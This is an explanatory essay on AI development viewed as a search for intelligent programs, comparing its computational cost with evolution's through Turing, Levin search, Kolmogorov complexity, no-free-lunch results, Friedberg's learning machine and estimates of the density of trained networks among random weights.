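# AI development as a search for intelligent programs, and how its cost compares with evolution's

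## What it means to call AI development a search

Artificial intelligence (AI) development means producing computer programs that behave intelligently. It can be described as a search through all the programs a computer could run for one that can, for example, hold a conversation or prove a theorem. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it this way in 1948, near the field's beginning. The description is still useful because it lets people estimate how hard it is to build an intelligent machine by asking how many candidate programs someone has to try and how much computation each try takes.

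Biological evolution is the main reason to take seriously the idea that AI development is a search. Evolution also tried many designs and kept some, and it is the only search known to have produced general intelligence without help from anything already intelligent. Researchers have therefore used its total computation as a rough guide to how much an artificial search might need. Its usefulness as a guide depends on how similar the two searches are, and comparing them requires a common vocabulary.

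### The parts of a search and what they cost

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out. Computers store programs as strings of digits, so every program is also a number, usually a very long one. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers design the network's layout, and an automatic process called training sets the weights.

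The search space is the set of all candidates a search could try, such as all programs up to a given length or all settings of a network's weights. An evaluation is one test of one candidate, such as running a program on a task or letting an organism live out its life. The fitness function measures how good a candidate is, for example by the share of exam questions a program answers correctly or the number of offspring an organism leaves. The proposal rule picks the next candidate to test. Two searches with the same space and fitness function can need enormously different numbers of evaluations because their proposal rules differ, and much of the argument about evolution and AI depends on this difference.

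The price itself follows a simple formula:

total cost = number of evaluations × cost per evaluation

For computers, the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it slightly more widely, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second, and people often confuse the two. In a discussion of the online post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, one researcher complained that readers kept mistaking a count of executed operations for a measure of performance. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took on the order of 10^23 FLOP to train. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform that many operations.

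Estimates of this kind are often uncertain by a factor of ten. The research organisation Epoch AI grades the training computation figures in its database of AI models. A "likely" figure may be ten times too high or too low, and a "speculative" one may be off by a factor of 31.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* page also applies the cost formula to the original Transformer, the 2017 network design from which most language models descend. Training took 300,000 steps, each using 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Running the network on one token takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP, and working out how each weight should then change takes about twice that. One step therefore takes 25,000 × 3 × 3.1 × 10^8, or about 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP, and 300,000 steps take about 7 × 10^18. In search terms, training evaluated 300,000 settings of the weights, one after another, on 25,000 tokens each. One third of the compute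 went on testing the settings and two thirds on the proposal rule, so "cost per evaluation" has to include the compute used to decide what to try next.

### Systems that search, and the search for systems

People who say that AI is search often mean that AI systems search while they are running, rather than that developing them is a search. A chess program, for example, looks through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. In their 1975 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that any symbol-processing system, human or machine, solves problems by generating candidate solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. Chess programs at the time sometimes examined a million branches to choose a move, while the strongest human players seldom explored more than a hundred.

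That thesis is about how a finished system works, while the claim that AI development is a search is about how the system was made. Either can be true without the other, as examples from chess show.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million weights to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would score a move. When it plays, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without looking ahead to later moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Training the network, however, was a large search. It took ten million steps through the space of weight settings and used 15 billion scores, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to produce. More recent networks use even less computation per move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*,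 worked with one that chooses its move in a single pass. They call such networks master strength rather than using the popular label "grandmaster", because the evidence comes from fast online games and from games against other programs, and the 2895-rated network was rated only 2299 in an engine tournament.

Searching during play still helps a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, with and without look-ahead. Its network alone rated 2292, but the engine rated 2858 when it ran 400 simulated continuations before each move. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes as the strongest engine of its time, also relies on classical move search. But switching on look-ahead doesn't change the weights in Leela's network, which came from training. How many moves the engine examines is a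 separate question from how much computation its training took, or how much it would take to find a program far more general than a chess player.

### Turing's version

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing observed that a typical problem requiring initiative has the form "find a number n such that", followed by some condition. Searching for a program fits this form, because programs can be numbered so that it is easy to work out the program from its number, or the number from the program. He suggested assuming that all problems reduce to this form until someone found one that plainly did not.

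The crudest way to solve such a problem is to test the integers in order. Turing thought this would work only in the simplest cases, because the number of the desired program would normally lie somewhere between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000. Such programs are about 1,000 to 1,000,000 binary digits long, or 125 bytes to 125 kilobytes, and even 2^1000 integers are far too many to test one by one.

He then distinguished three kinds of search. In an intellectual search, a brain looks for combinations with some wanted property. The genetical or evolutionary search is for combinations of genes with survival value. The human community as a whole carries out the cultural search, in which each person spends some twenty years learning other people's techniques and may then add a few discoveries. AI development draws on all three, since engineers think up designs, build on one another's published work, and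 use an automatic process of trial and adjustment to set the weights.

Turing also took the success of the genetical search as some confirmation that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. A search produced brains, but that does not show that brains work by searching, just as training a chess network does not show that the network looks ahead.

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing estimated how long it would take to write the program by hand instead. The paper proposed the imitation game, in which a judge puts typed questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play it well. At his own rate of about 1,000 digits of program a day, sixty workers would produce 60,000 digits a day, which over fifty years (18,250 days) comes to about 1.1 ×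 10^9, the amount required. The estimate holds, he added, only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so it allows for no failed candidates. He remarked that some quicker method seemed desirable.

Turing proposed building a simple machine that could learn, a "child machine", and then educating it. He did not expect the first attempt to produce a good one, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

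Turing hoped that this would go faster than evolution, for two reasons that bear on the two factors in the cost formula. First, survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to judge a candidate sooner, so each evaluation takes less time. Second, the experimenter is not restricted to random mutations. Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it, and so needs fewer evaluations. Turing gave no figure for either saving.

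Turing's plan has two layers, and the distinction matters for any comparison with evolution. The outer search looks for a system that can learn, which he called the child machine. The inner learning is the child machine's education. For animals, evolution is the outer search, and what an individual learns in its lifetime is the inner learning. Turing noticed that the inner learning is also a search, for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher.

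### Brute force, cumulative selection and diagnosis

Searches also differ in how much they use the results of failed tries. In a brute-force search, earlier results have no effect on which candidate comes next. Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the 31st try. Drawing numbers at random avoids the need to keep a record, but some draws repeat earlier ones, and with 149 numbers and one solution it takes 149 draws on average. Counting is faster here because the answer is near the start. Turing worried that counting might have to get through an enormous block without solutions first, and he preferred random draws when there are many solutions.

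Cumulative selection keeps the better candidates from each round and varies them to make the next round's candidates. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100^10 combinations, so a burglar with no clues would try about half of them, or 5 × 10^19, before the door opened. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time. Each dial then takes about 50 tries, and the whole safe about 500.

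The saving comes entirely from the clicks, which reveal when a combination is partly right. Simon warned that the safe, as a model of evolution, may exaggerate this benefit. Its dials are also independent of one another, whereas a change to one instruction in a program can easily break ten others. Some problems provide no such clues. Newell and Simon point out that if solutions are scattered through the space with no pattern, no search will do better on average than random trying.

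The remaining method is to use knowledge of why a candidate failed. Newell and Simon illustrate it with an equation from school algebra, 7X + 3 = 2X + 18. A brute-force search would substitute one number after another. A pupil instead compares the equation with the form a solution must have, "X = something", and sees how they differ. The 2X on the right is unwanted, so the pupil subtracts it from both sides and gets 5X + 3 = 18. The 3 on the left is also unwanted, and subtracting it leaves 5X = 15. Dividing by 5 gives X = 3. The pupil needs only three steps and makes no wrong guesses, because each remaining fault determines the next change and the pupil already knows which changes leave the solution intact.

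A test that returns only pass or fail cannot support this kind of search by itself. Turing made a similar point about teaching by reward and punishment: the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied, so the teacher needs another way to communicate. Neural network training falls between the examples of the clicking safe and the algebra. It gives a direction in which to adjust every weight at once, which is far more information than a score, but it does not explain the error in terms an engineer could reason about.

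### What the framing leaves out

The cost formula doesn't include the work of choosing a space to search and a test to apply. Newell and Simon held that a problem needs a test for solutions, a way to generate candidates, and a space that can represent both the starting point and the goal. In 1975 they considered how a system comes up with a suitable space to be a research question that was still wide open. Turing had to make such choices too. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because he thought the original was too vague to discuss. He did not know whether machines should start with chess or spoken English, and thought people should try both.

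A search selects whatever scores well on its test, so a poor test can lead it to a worse program. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their chess network only on puzzles, it improved more at tactical puzzles than any other version in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points in actual play. A search that used puzzle accuracy as its fitness function would have ranked that version first.

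Developers do notice such things, and they respond by changing the test or the network's design, which also changes the space being searched. AI development is therefore more like a series of searches, each set up in light of what went wrong before, than one search with fixed rules. Epoch AI's figure for a model's training computation covers that model and any earlier model built into it. It leaves out the designs the developers tried and dropped, just as Turing's estimate left out work thrown in the wastepaper basket, so the computation used in a successful training run is a lower bound on the total for the search that led to it.

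## The number of programs and the cost of trying them all

Each binary digit, or bit, of a program can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^n strings of n bits. Adding one bit doubles the number of strings, and adding ten multiplies it by 1,024. Most strings do nothing useful when a computer runs them. A programmer can avoid many of the useless ones by generating only strings that follow the grammar of a programming language, but the number of remaining strings still grows exponentially with length.

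The number of possible programs becomes unmanageable even at very short lengths. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an early survey of AI, Minsky estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10^120 move choices. He thought that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to get through them. The number of possible strings of 400 bits is slightly larger than that, and 400 bits is only 50 bytes, about the length of a short sentence.

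The number of bits needed to describe an intelligent system depends on what counts as its description. Turing guessed that a machine would need 10^9 bits to play the imitation game well. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The weights of a large language model take far more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take about 8 × 10^12 bits at 8 bits each.

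The code that trains a language model is much shorter than the weights it produces. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training small language models, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, the two files total roughly 2 × 10^5 bits, within the range Turing gave in 1948 for the programs he had in mind.

| Description | Length in bits | Strings of that length |
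|---|---|---|
| Code that trains a small language model | 2 × 10^5 | about 10^60,000 |
| Turing's guess for the imitation game | 10^9 | about 10^(3 × 10^8) |
| Human genome | 6 × 10^9 | about 10^(1.8 × 10^9) |
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 8 × 10^12 | about 10^(2.4 × 10^12) |

These descriptions leave out different things. A genome needs a living cell to read it, and it contains nothing that a person learns after birth. Training code leaves out the software libraries and the huge amount of text it needs, while the weights already hold the results of learning. A developer who has the text can therefore search the space of learning systems, which is much smaller than the space of weight settings. But each evaluation takes more computation, because the developer has to train a learning system before testing it.

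### The shortest adequate program

Programs of very different lengths can produce the same behaviour. A program that multiplies three-digit numbers could store a table of all 810,000 products or use a few lines of code to do long multiplication. The table is thousands of times longer, but its length doesn't mean that a program for multiplication is hard to find.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff developed the concept independently in the 1960s. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator added in front of it.

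Most strings have no such shortcut. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n − k bits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of n bits. With k = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

For AI development, the length that matters is that of the shortest program that passes the searcher's chosen test of intelligence. A search from shortest to longest would reach that program before any other that passes, regardless of the length of the programs that engineers or evolution found.

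Nobody knows the length of the shortest intelligent program. Any working program gives an upper limit, if we also count everything else it needs to run. A lower limit is much harder to get, because we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. No general procedure can settle all such cases, so none can compute Kolmogorov complexity. For a blind search, a length of 100,000 bits rather than 1,000 multiplies the number of candidates by 2^99,000.

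### Levin's universal search

Programs that never stop also complicate the search itself. If the searcher waits for each program to finish before starting the next, the first endless one blocks all the rest. With a time limit, the search misses any good program that needs longer. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a way to avoid both problems. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), he stated that if a computer can check a proposed answer to a problem quickly, as it can with a route through a maze, then the problem has a search algorithm that is as fast as possible up to a constant factor.

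The method divides running time among all programs and gives the short ones more. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, writes it as a loop:

1. Set a time budget t of 2 steps.
2. Take every program of up to log2(t) bits, shortest first, and run each for t × 2^(−l) steps, where l is its length in bits.
3. Check any answer a program gives, and stop if it is correct.
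4. If no answer is correct, double t and go back to step 2.

Each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most the budget, so a round with budget t takes at most t steps. Because the budget doubles each round, all the rounds up to a final budget T take less than 2T steps. A program of l bits that needs s steps, including the check, succeeds in the first round whose budget is at least 2^l × s. That budget is less than twice 2^l × s, so the whole search takes less than four times 2^l × s steps.

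Suppose the program that solves a problem has 40 bits and needs 1,000 steps. The product 2^40 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10^15. In the round with a budget of 2^49, the program gets 512 steps, which is too few. In the next round it gets 1,024 and solves the problem. By then the search has used fewer than 2.3 × 10^15 steps, or about 26 days on a processor that performs a billion steps per second.

For a program of 1,000 bits, which would fit in a single text message, the same calculation gives about 10^304 steps. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 by now.

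Better scheduling would hardly help. Someone who knew only that the answer had 40 bits and ran for 1,000 steps might still have to run all 2^40 candidates for 1,000 steps each. Levin's method needs neither piece of information and takes at most about four times as many steps.

The method also doesn't always find the shortest program first, because it counts time as well as length. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) defines a version of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so one extra bit adds as much as doubling the running time. By this measure, a 30-bit program that runs for a million steps is about as hard to find as a 40-bit program that runs for a thousand.

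### Optimal, but only up to a constant

The claim that Levin search is optimal concerns how its running time grows as a problem gets larger. For any given solving program, the factor 2^l stays the same whether the maze has ten squares or ten million. *Towards Practical Universal Search* (Schaul and Schmidhuber, 2010) describes the method as asymptotically the fastest, meaning fastest for sufficiently large cases, when nothing is known about a problem except a quick way to verify solutions.

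A problem may have to be very large to count as "sufficiently large" in the theorem. Suppose a 100-bit program solves a maze of n squares in n^2 steps, and a cruder program, already known, takes 2^n steps. Levin search takes about 2^100 × n^2 steps, so it overtakes the crude program at about 114 squares, where both need about 2 × 10^34 steps. Nobody could run either method for that long, so the theorem, though true, has no practical benefit here.

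Chedid blames this huge constant for the method's limited practical use. Levin is less sure that the constant has to be huge. He argues that human brains evolved for life in the trees yet can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must contain an efficient, general guessing method. Each unnecessary bit in a candidate's description doubles the search time, and Levin suspects that brains describe candidates in a language that wastes very few bits. He calls this "just a feeling" and leaves open whether any algorithm for the hardest search problems comes within a factor of ten of the best possible.

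Levin's argument makes it plausible that a good language for guessing exists, but it gives no reason to think that a blind search could find that language with little computation. Levin's comparison doesn't count the very long evolutionary search that produced human brains or the years humans spend learning mathematics from other people.

Another difficulty is that testing a program for intelligence is slow, and the running time in Levin's formula includes the test. If the test is a five-minute conversation with a program that performs a billion steps a second, each test takes 3 × 10^11 steps, and finding even a 40-bit program takes about 3 × 10^23 steps. The search would also need a judge for about a trillion conversations.

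### Searching proofs and reusing solutions

Two later methods reduce the constant in different ways. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from a formal specification of the problem, which can simply be a slow program that solves it, and looks for a faster program with the same output. The algorithm does three things at once:

- With 10% of its time it lists all possible proofs in a formal system and picks out any that show both that some program matches the specification and that its running time stays under a stated bound.
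- With another 10% it calculates those bounds for the case at hand, to see which program should finish soonest.
- With the remaining 80% it runs the most promising program so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching whenever a better one turns up.

The total running time of Hutter's algorithm is at most 5 times the proven time bound of the best program, plus a term for calculating that bound, plus a constant. So if a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers exists, and somebody could in principle prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm will come within a factor of five of its speed on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered it.

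The exponential computing time is still there, but Hutter has moved it into the terms he adds. The constant is about 40 × 2^(L+1), multiplied by a term that grows with L^2, where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the first part alone is about 9 × 10^302. Hutter calls his bounds on these constants "tremendous" and says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Intelligence is one of these, because no one has a formal specification of it from which to start a proof.

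Chedid claims that his own variation replaces the constant with a factor that grows only as L^2. But his algorithm writes out a proof of L bits in full only after its budget reaches L × 2^L steps. His bound therefore assumes a case so large that solving it takes that many steps anyway.

Reusing old solutions is a more promising way to shorten the search. Chedid credits Solomonoff with the idea, in 1985, of writing a new program as a list of references to programs that solved earlier problems. Suppose a 200-bit program consists of four 50-bit parts, each of which solves a simpler problem. A blind search for the whole program takes about 2^200 tries. If a library of 1,024 earlier solutions contains the four parts, each reference takes 10 bits, so the new program is only 40 bits long and takes about 2^40 tries to find. Even finding all 1,024 library programs by blind search, at 50 bits each,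 would take only about 2^60 tries.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) describes a system built on this principle, usually called OOPS. It is given a series of problems and stores each program that solves one. It spends part of its time on new programs that call or edit the stored ones and part on programs written from scratch, so useless old solutions cannot slow it down much. In an experiment, OOPS first solved tasks about simple strings of symbols and then found a general solver for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Reusing its earlier work made the second search about a thousand times faster, equivalent to shortening the program by ten bits.

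OOPS also replaces program length with a more general quantity, the probability the searcher assigned to each program in advance. *The New AI* defines a search as bias-optimal if it finds any solution as soon as the total search time, multiplied by that solution's probability, reaches the time needed to create and test it. Finding a solution with a probability of one in a million then takes about a million times as long as testing it, whatever its length. Levin's method is roughly the special case in which a program's probability is 2^(−length).

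Similar rules apply to other searches. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) presents LevinTS, an algorithm that looks for sequences of actions that reach a goal. It is guided by a policy, which assigns a probability to each sequence. The higher the probability of a successful sequence, the lower the guaranteed limit on search time. A long program therefore need not take much computation to find, if the searcher knows enough to give it a high probability.

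### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem in 1997 that Altenberg (2016) summarizes in *Evolutionary Computation* as showing that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all problems. This can seem to rule out good general search methods.

The exact statement is narrower. It covers a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every function that assigns a score to each candidate, with all these functions weighted equally. If any two search rules each make m tests and never test the same candidate twice, every possible sequence of m scores comes up as often under one rule as under the other. Any measure of success based only on those scores, such as the best one so far, therefore has the same average for both rules.

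A small example shows why. If three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions assigning scores to them. One rule always tests A and then B. Another tests A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Each rule finds a 1 within two tests for six of the eight functions. The second rule uses A's score to choose the next test, but this doesn't help, because across all eight functions A's score carries no information about B's or C's. For the same reason, a rule that moves towards good candidates does no better on average than one that moves away from them.

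The theorem averages over all possible functions, however, and nearly all of them are patternless. If the candidates are the 2^40 strings of 40 bits and each scores 0 or 1, then a function is a list of about 10^12 bits. By the counting argument for Kolmogorov complexity, fewer than one such list in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than itself. The problems people want to solve come from a tiny and unusually orderly part of this set. For example, "Run the program on these hundred exam questions and see whether it gets ninety right" takes a few pages to write down, and it determines the score of every candidate.

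The theorem still allows a search to do better than chance on real problems, but only if the search rule matches the structure of the problem. A burglar who listens for clicks does well on Simon's defective safe because each click depends on only one dial. If the clicks were misleading, he would do worse by listening than by ignoring them.

### Friedberg's learning machine

Something like this happened in one of the first experiments in which a computer searched for programs. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) reported that Richard Friedberg, a second-year medical student at Harvard, ran it in the summer of 1957 on an IBM 704 at the company's research centre in Poughkeepsie. The 704 simulated a very simple computer that Friedberg called Herman, together with a "teacher" that checked Herman's results and a "learner" that changed Herman's program.

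Herman's programs had 64 instructions, each in a numbered location. A typical task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and put the result in a given place. In the procedure Friedberg described in 1958, the learner ran one program after another and recorded which instructions were present when a program succeeded. For each location, it favoured the instruction most often associated with success. This is a kind of cumulative selection, applied to single instructions.

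Herman learned to solve some very simple problems, but it failed several hundred thousand times before its first success on one of the easiest. According to Minsky, the machine needed about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about".

Minsky blamed part of the failure on what he called the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills. When a score changes smoothly as the candidate changes, a search can try a small change in each direction and follow whichever improves the score most. The effort of finding the best direction then grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable parts, whereas the effort of blind search grows exponentially. In Friedberg's space, though, changing one instruction usually made either no difference to the score or a very large one. Small steps therefore left the machine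 testing programs much like the ones that had just failed, when fresh random programs would have covered more of the space.

He also saw a problem of credit assignment, or working out which parts of a system contributed to its success. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, but the learner gave credit to each of the 64 locations more or less separately. An instruction could therefore gain credit just for being present when other instructions produced the success.

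In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to improve the machine. They changed the learning procedure and supplied some useful instructions at the start, and the machine then did only a little worse than chance. Versions with the scoring mechanism generally did better than versions without it, so they concluded that grading individual instructions could help a machine learn. Minsky thought instead that the changes had only made the search take larger and more random steps, which brought its results closer to chance. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before accepting that the machine was learning.

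The disagreement is partly about which comparison to make. Scoring could well have helped this machine even if the machine as a whole was still slower than random drawing. Minsky's comparison with random drawing is more useful for estimating the cost of a search, because a selection mechanism isn't worth using if it takes longer than having none.

Some recent systems evolve computer code by asking a large language model to modify and combine existing programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested such systems against simpler methods with the same budget, including one that draws each program from the model independently, without using earlier results. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the code-evolution system. These random draws are very different from Herman's, because a language model has already learned what sensible programs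 look like. But the result shows that an evolutionary mechanism may contribute little to the success of a system that uses it.

Friedberg and colleagues did succeed when they divided a problem into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty. This shortens the search for the same reason as in the example of Simon's safe. If each of two parts takes 300,000 blind tries, a test that recognises each part separately cuts the search from about 9 × 10^10 tries to 600,000. Minsky noted that this success did not involve scoring instructions. He concluded that, unless its designers gave it advanced abilities from the start, a learning system could reach very hard problems only through a graded series of easier ones, each solvable with methods from those before it. The only other possibility he allowed was exploration on a fantastic scale, of a kind "found perhaps only in the history of organic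 evolution".

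## How rare intelligent programs are

A blind search through an enormous space can still be short if good candidates are common. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, but finding one that ends in 0 by drawing at random takes only two tries on average. The density of solutions is the probability that a candidate drawn from a stated distribution is good enough. If the density is p, a blind search takes 1/p tries on average. When p is small, there is about a 37% chance of having found nothing after 1/p tries, and about a 5% chance after 3/p tries.

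Interesting programs are so rare that it is easier to work with the logarithm of their density. If a fraction p of programs solve a problem, finding a solution takes log2(1/p) bits of selection, and each extra bit doubles the expected number of random tries.

| Target of the search | Density | Bits of selection | Expected blind tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string ending in 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Turing's number between 50 and 200 | 1 in 149 | 7.2 | 149 |
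| Sixteen yes-or-no answers, all correct | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 65,536 |
| The combination of Simon's ten-dial safe | 1 in 10^20 | 66 | 10^20 |
| One particular string of 1,000 bits | 1 in 10^301 | 1,000 | 10^301 |

Bits add up when requirements are independent. Each dial of Simon's safe needs 6.6 bits, so getting all ten right at once takes 66 bits. The clicks let the burglar solve the dials one at a time, at 6.6 bits each.

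A density has no meaning until someone specifies how the candidates are drawn. Five random letters spell a particular word about once in 12 million tries, which is 23.5 bits. Drawing at random from a list of 10,000 five-letter words that includes it finds it about once in 10,000 tries, or 13.3 bits, because whoever compiled the list has already done about ten bits of the selection.

### The odds of drawing a language model at random

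Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated such a density for Pythia 31M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI with about 31 million weights. Before training, a program sets the weights to random numbers from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions centred on zero. Scherlis and Belrose asked how likely it was that a model with these random weights would already behave like the trained one.

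Nobody could answer this by drawing networks and counting successes, so they measured the region of good settings from the inside:

1. Start at the trained weights and pick a random direction in the space of weight settings, which has one dimension for each weight.
2. Find how far the weights can move in that direction before the network's predictions differ too much from the trained model's.
3. Add up the probability that the starting distribution assigns to the settings along that line, allowing for the way volume grows with distance from the centre.
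4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

The limit in step 2 is an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. A nat is about 1.44 bits of information. The limit is small enough that the two networks have to predict text almost identically.

The estimated probability was about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing a specific atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. This probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of selection.

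Training the model took very little computation by comparison. EleutherAI trained each Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per weight per token, training a model with 3.1 × 10^7 weights takes 6 × 3.1 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^11, or about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s would finish in about an hour and a half. Training tested only about 143,000 settings of the weights.

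A blind search would have to test about 10^(360,000,000) settings. If each test used the 10,926 tokens of text on which Scherlis and Belrose compared networks, each would take about 7 × 10^11 FLOP, for a total of roughly 10^(360,000,012) FLOP. Suitable settings are so rare that using less compute per test would hardly help.

### Whether the figure can be right

The estimate implies about 39 bits of selection per weight, which looks impossible at first. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so the whole model fits in a file of about 5 × 10^8 bits. Choosing every bit by coin toss would produce that exact file with a probability of about 1 in 10^(1.5 × 10^8). This is vastly higher than the estimated probability, even though Scherlis and Belrose also accept near matches.

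Part of the explanation is that the two searchers draw from different distributions. A Gaussian distribution makes large values extremely unlikely. A weight z standard deviations from the centre takes about 0.72 × z^2 more bits to specify than one at the centre, so a weight seven standard deviations out takes 35 more. The 16-bit format needs no extra bits for large weights, because it has bit patterns for large and small numbers alike. If training moves many weights well outside their starting range, drawing from the starting distribution is a poor way to find the trained weights.

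The method also tends to understate the size of the region. Some changes to a network's weights barely affect its behaviour while others ruin it, so the region is very long in some directions and very short in others. A random direction is a mixture of all of them, and its short components soon take it outside the region. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of an ellipsoid extending 10 units along every axis, but a typical random direction leaves it after only 1.4 units. The estimated radius is then about 7 times too small, which over 31 million dimensions makes the estimated volume about 26 million orders of magnitude too small.

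Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling the flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume. The true volume is unlikely to be much smaller than they estimate, since the chance of overestimating it by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. The published probability is therefore best read as a lower limit.

The estimate is also a lower limit because it covers only the region around one trained network. Training again from different random numbers would give a model that predicts text about as well but makes different mistakes, and the estimate leaves out all such models. Some omissions matter little. For example, a layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 equivalent orderings, but counting them all takes only a few thousand off an exponent of 360 million. Loosening the standard doesn't make blind search practical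 either. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grows roughly as the allowed difference raised to half the number of weights. Allowing a difference of 1 nat instead of 0.01 would then lower the exponent by about 31 million, to about 330 million. The density of all networks that predict text as well as Pythia 31M must be higher than the published figure, but by an unknown amount.

Changing what the searcher draws has a much larger effect. A random string as long as the code that trains a small language model has at least about a 1 in 10^60,000 chance of matching that code. For someone who already has the training text and the software libraries, this cuts the number of zeros from 360 million to about 60,000, but the search is still hopeless.

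### Simple behaviours fill more of the space

Many different programs or weight settings can produce the same behaviour, and there are usually more of them for simple behaviours. Suppose a computer runs random bits as programs. If a 1,000-bit program prints the first million digits of pi, those digits will appear with a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). Most other strings of a million digits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself, so their probability is closer to 2^(−3,300,000).

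Something similar happens in neural networks. If a task depends on only a few weights, the others can take almost any value that doesn't interfere. When there are many weights, even a little extra freedom in each makes the volume enormously larger. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a region twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume. With only 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10^301.

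Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review the evidence that random weights favour simple behaviour. Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that the probability of getting a given function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. This bias towards simplicity also depends on the network's design and settings. When Mingard and colleagues weakened it by moving networks into a more chaotic regime, the networks did worse on new data.

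Maps from genes to biological structures have a similar bias. *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) examined the folded shapes of RNA molecules, clusters of proteins and a model of a gene network. In all three, simple and symmetrical structures were exponentially more common than complex ones. A symmetrical cluster takes less genetic information to specify, because one instruction can specify every copy of a repeated part. Random mutation therefore produces such structures more often, before natural selection has any effect.

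The density of a behaviour also affects how much data a learner needs to identify it. Pakman and colleagues explain that a blind search for a target with density p goes through about 1/p other candidates first, and the training examples have to rule those out. If each example eliminates half of the wrong candidates, 20 examples cut a million of them to about one, so a target that takes 20 bits of selection needs roughly 20 examples, however many weights the network has.

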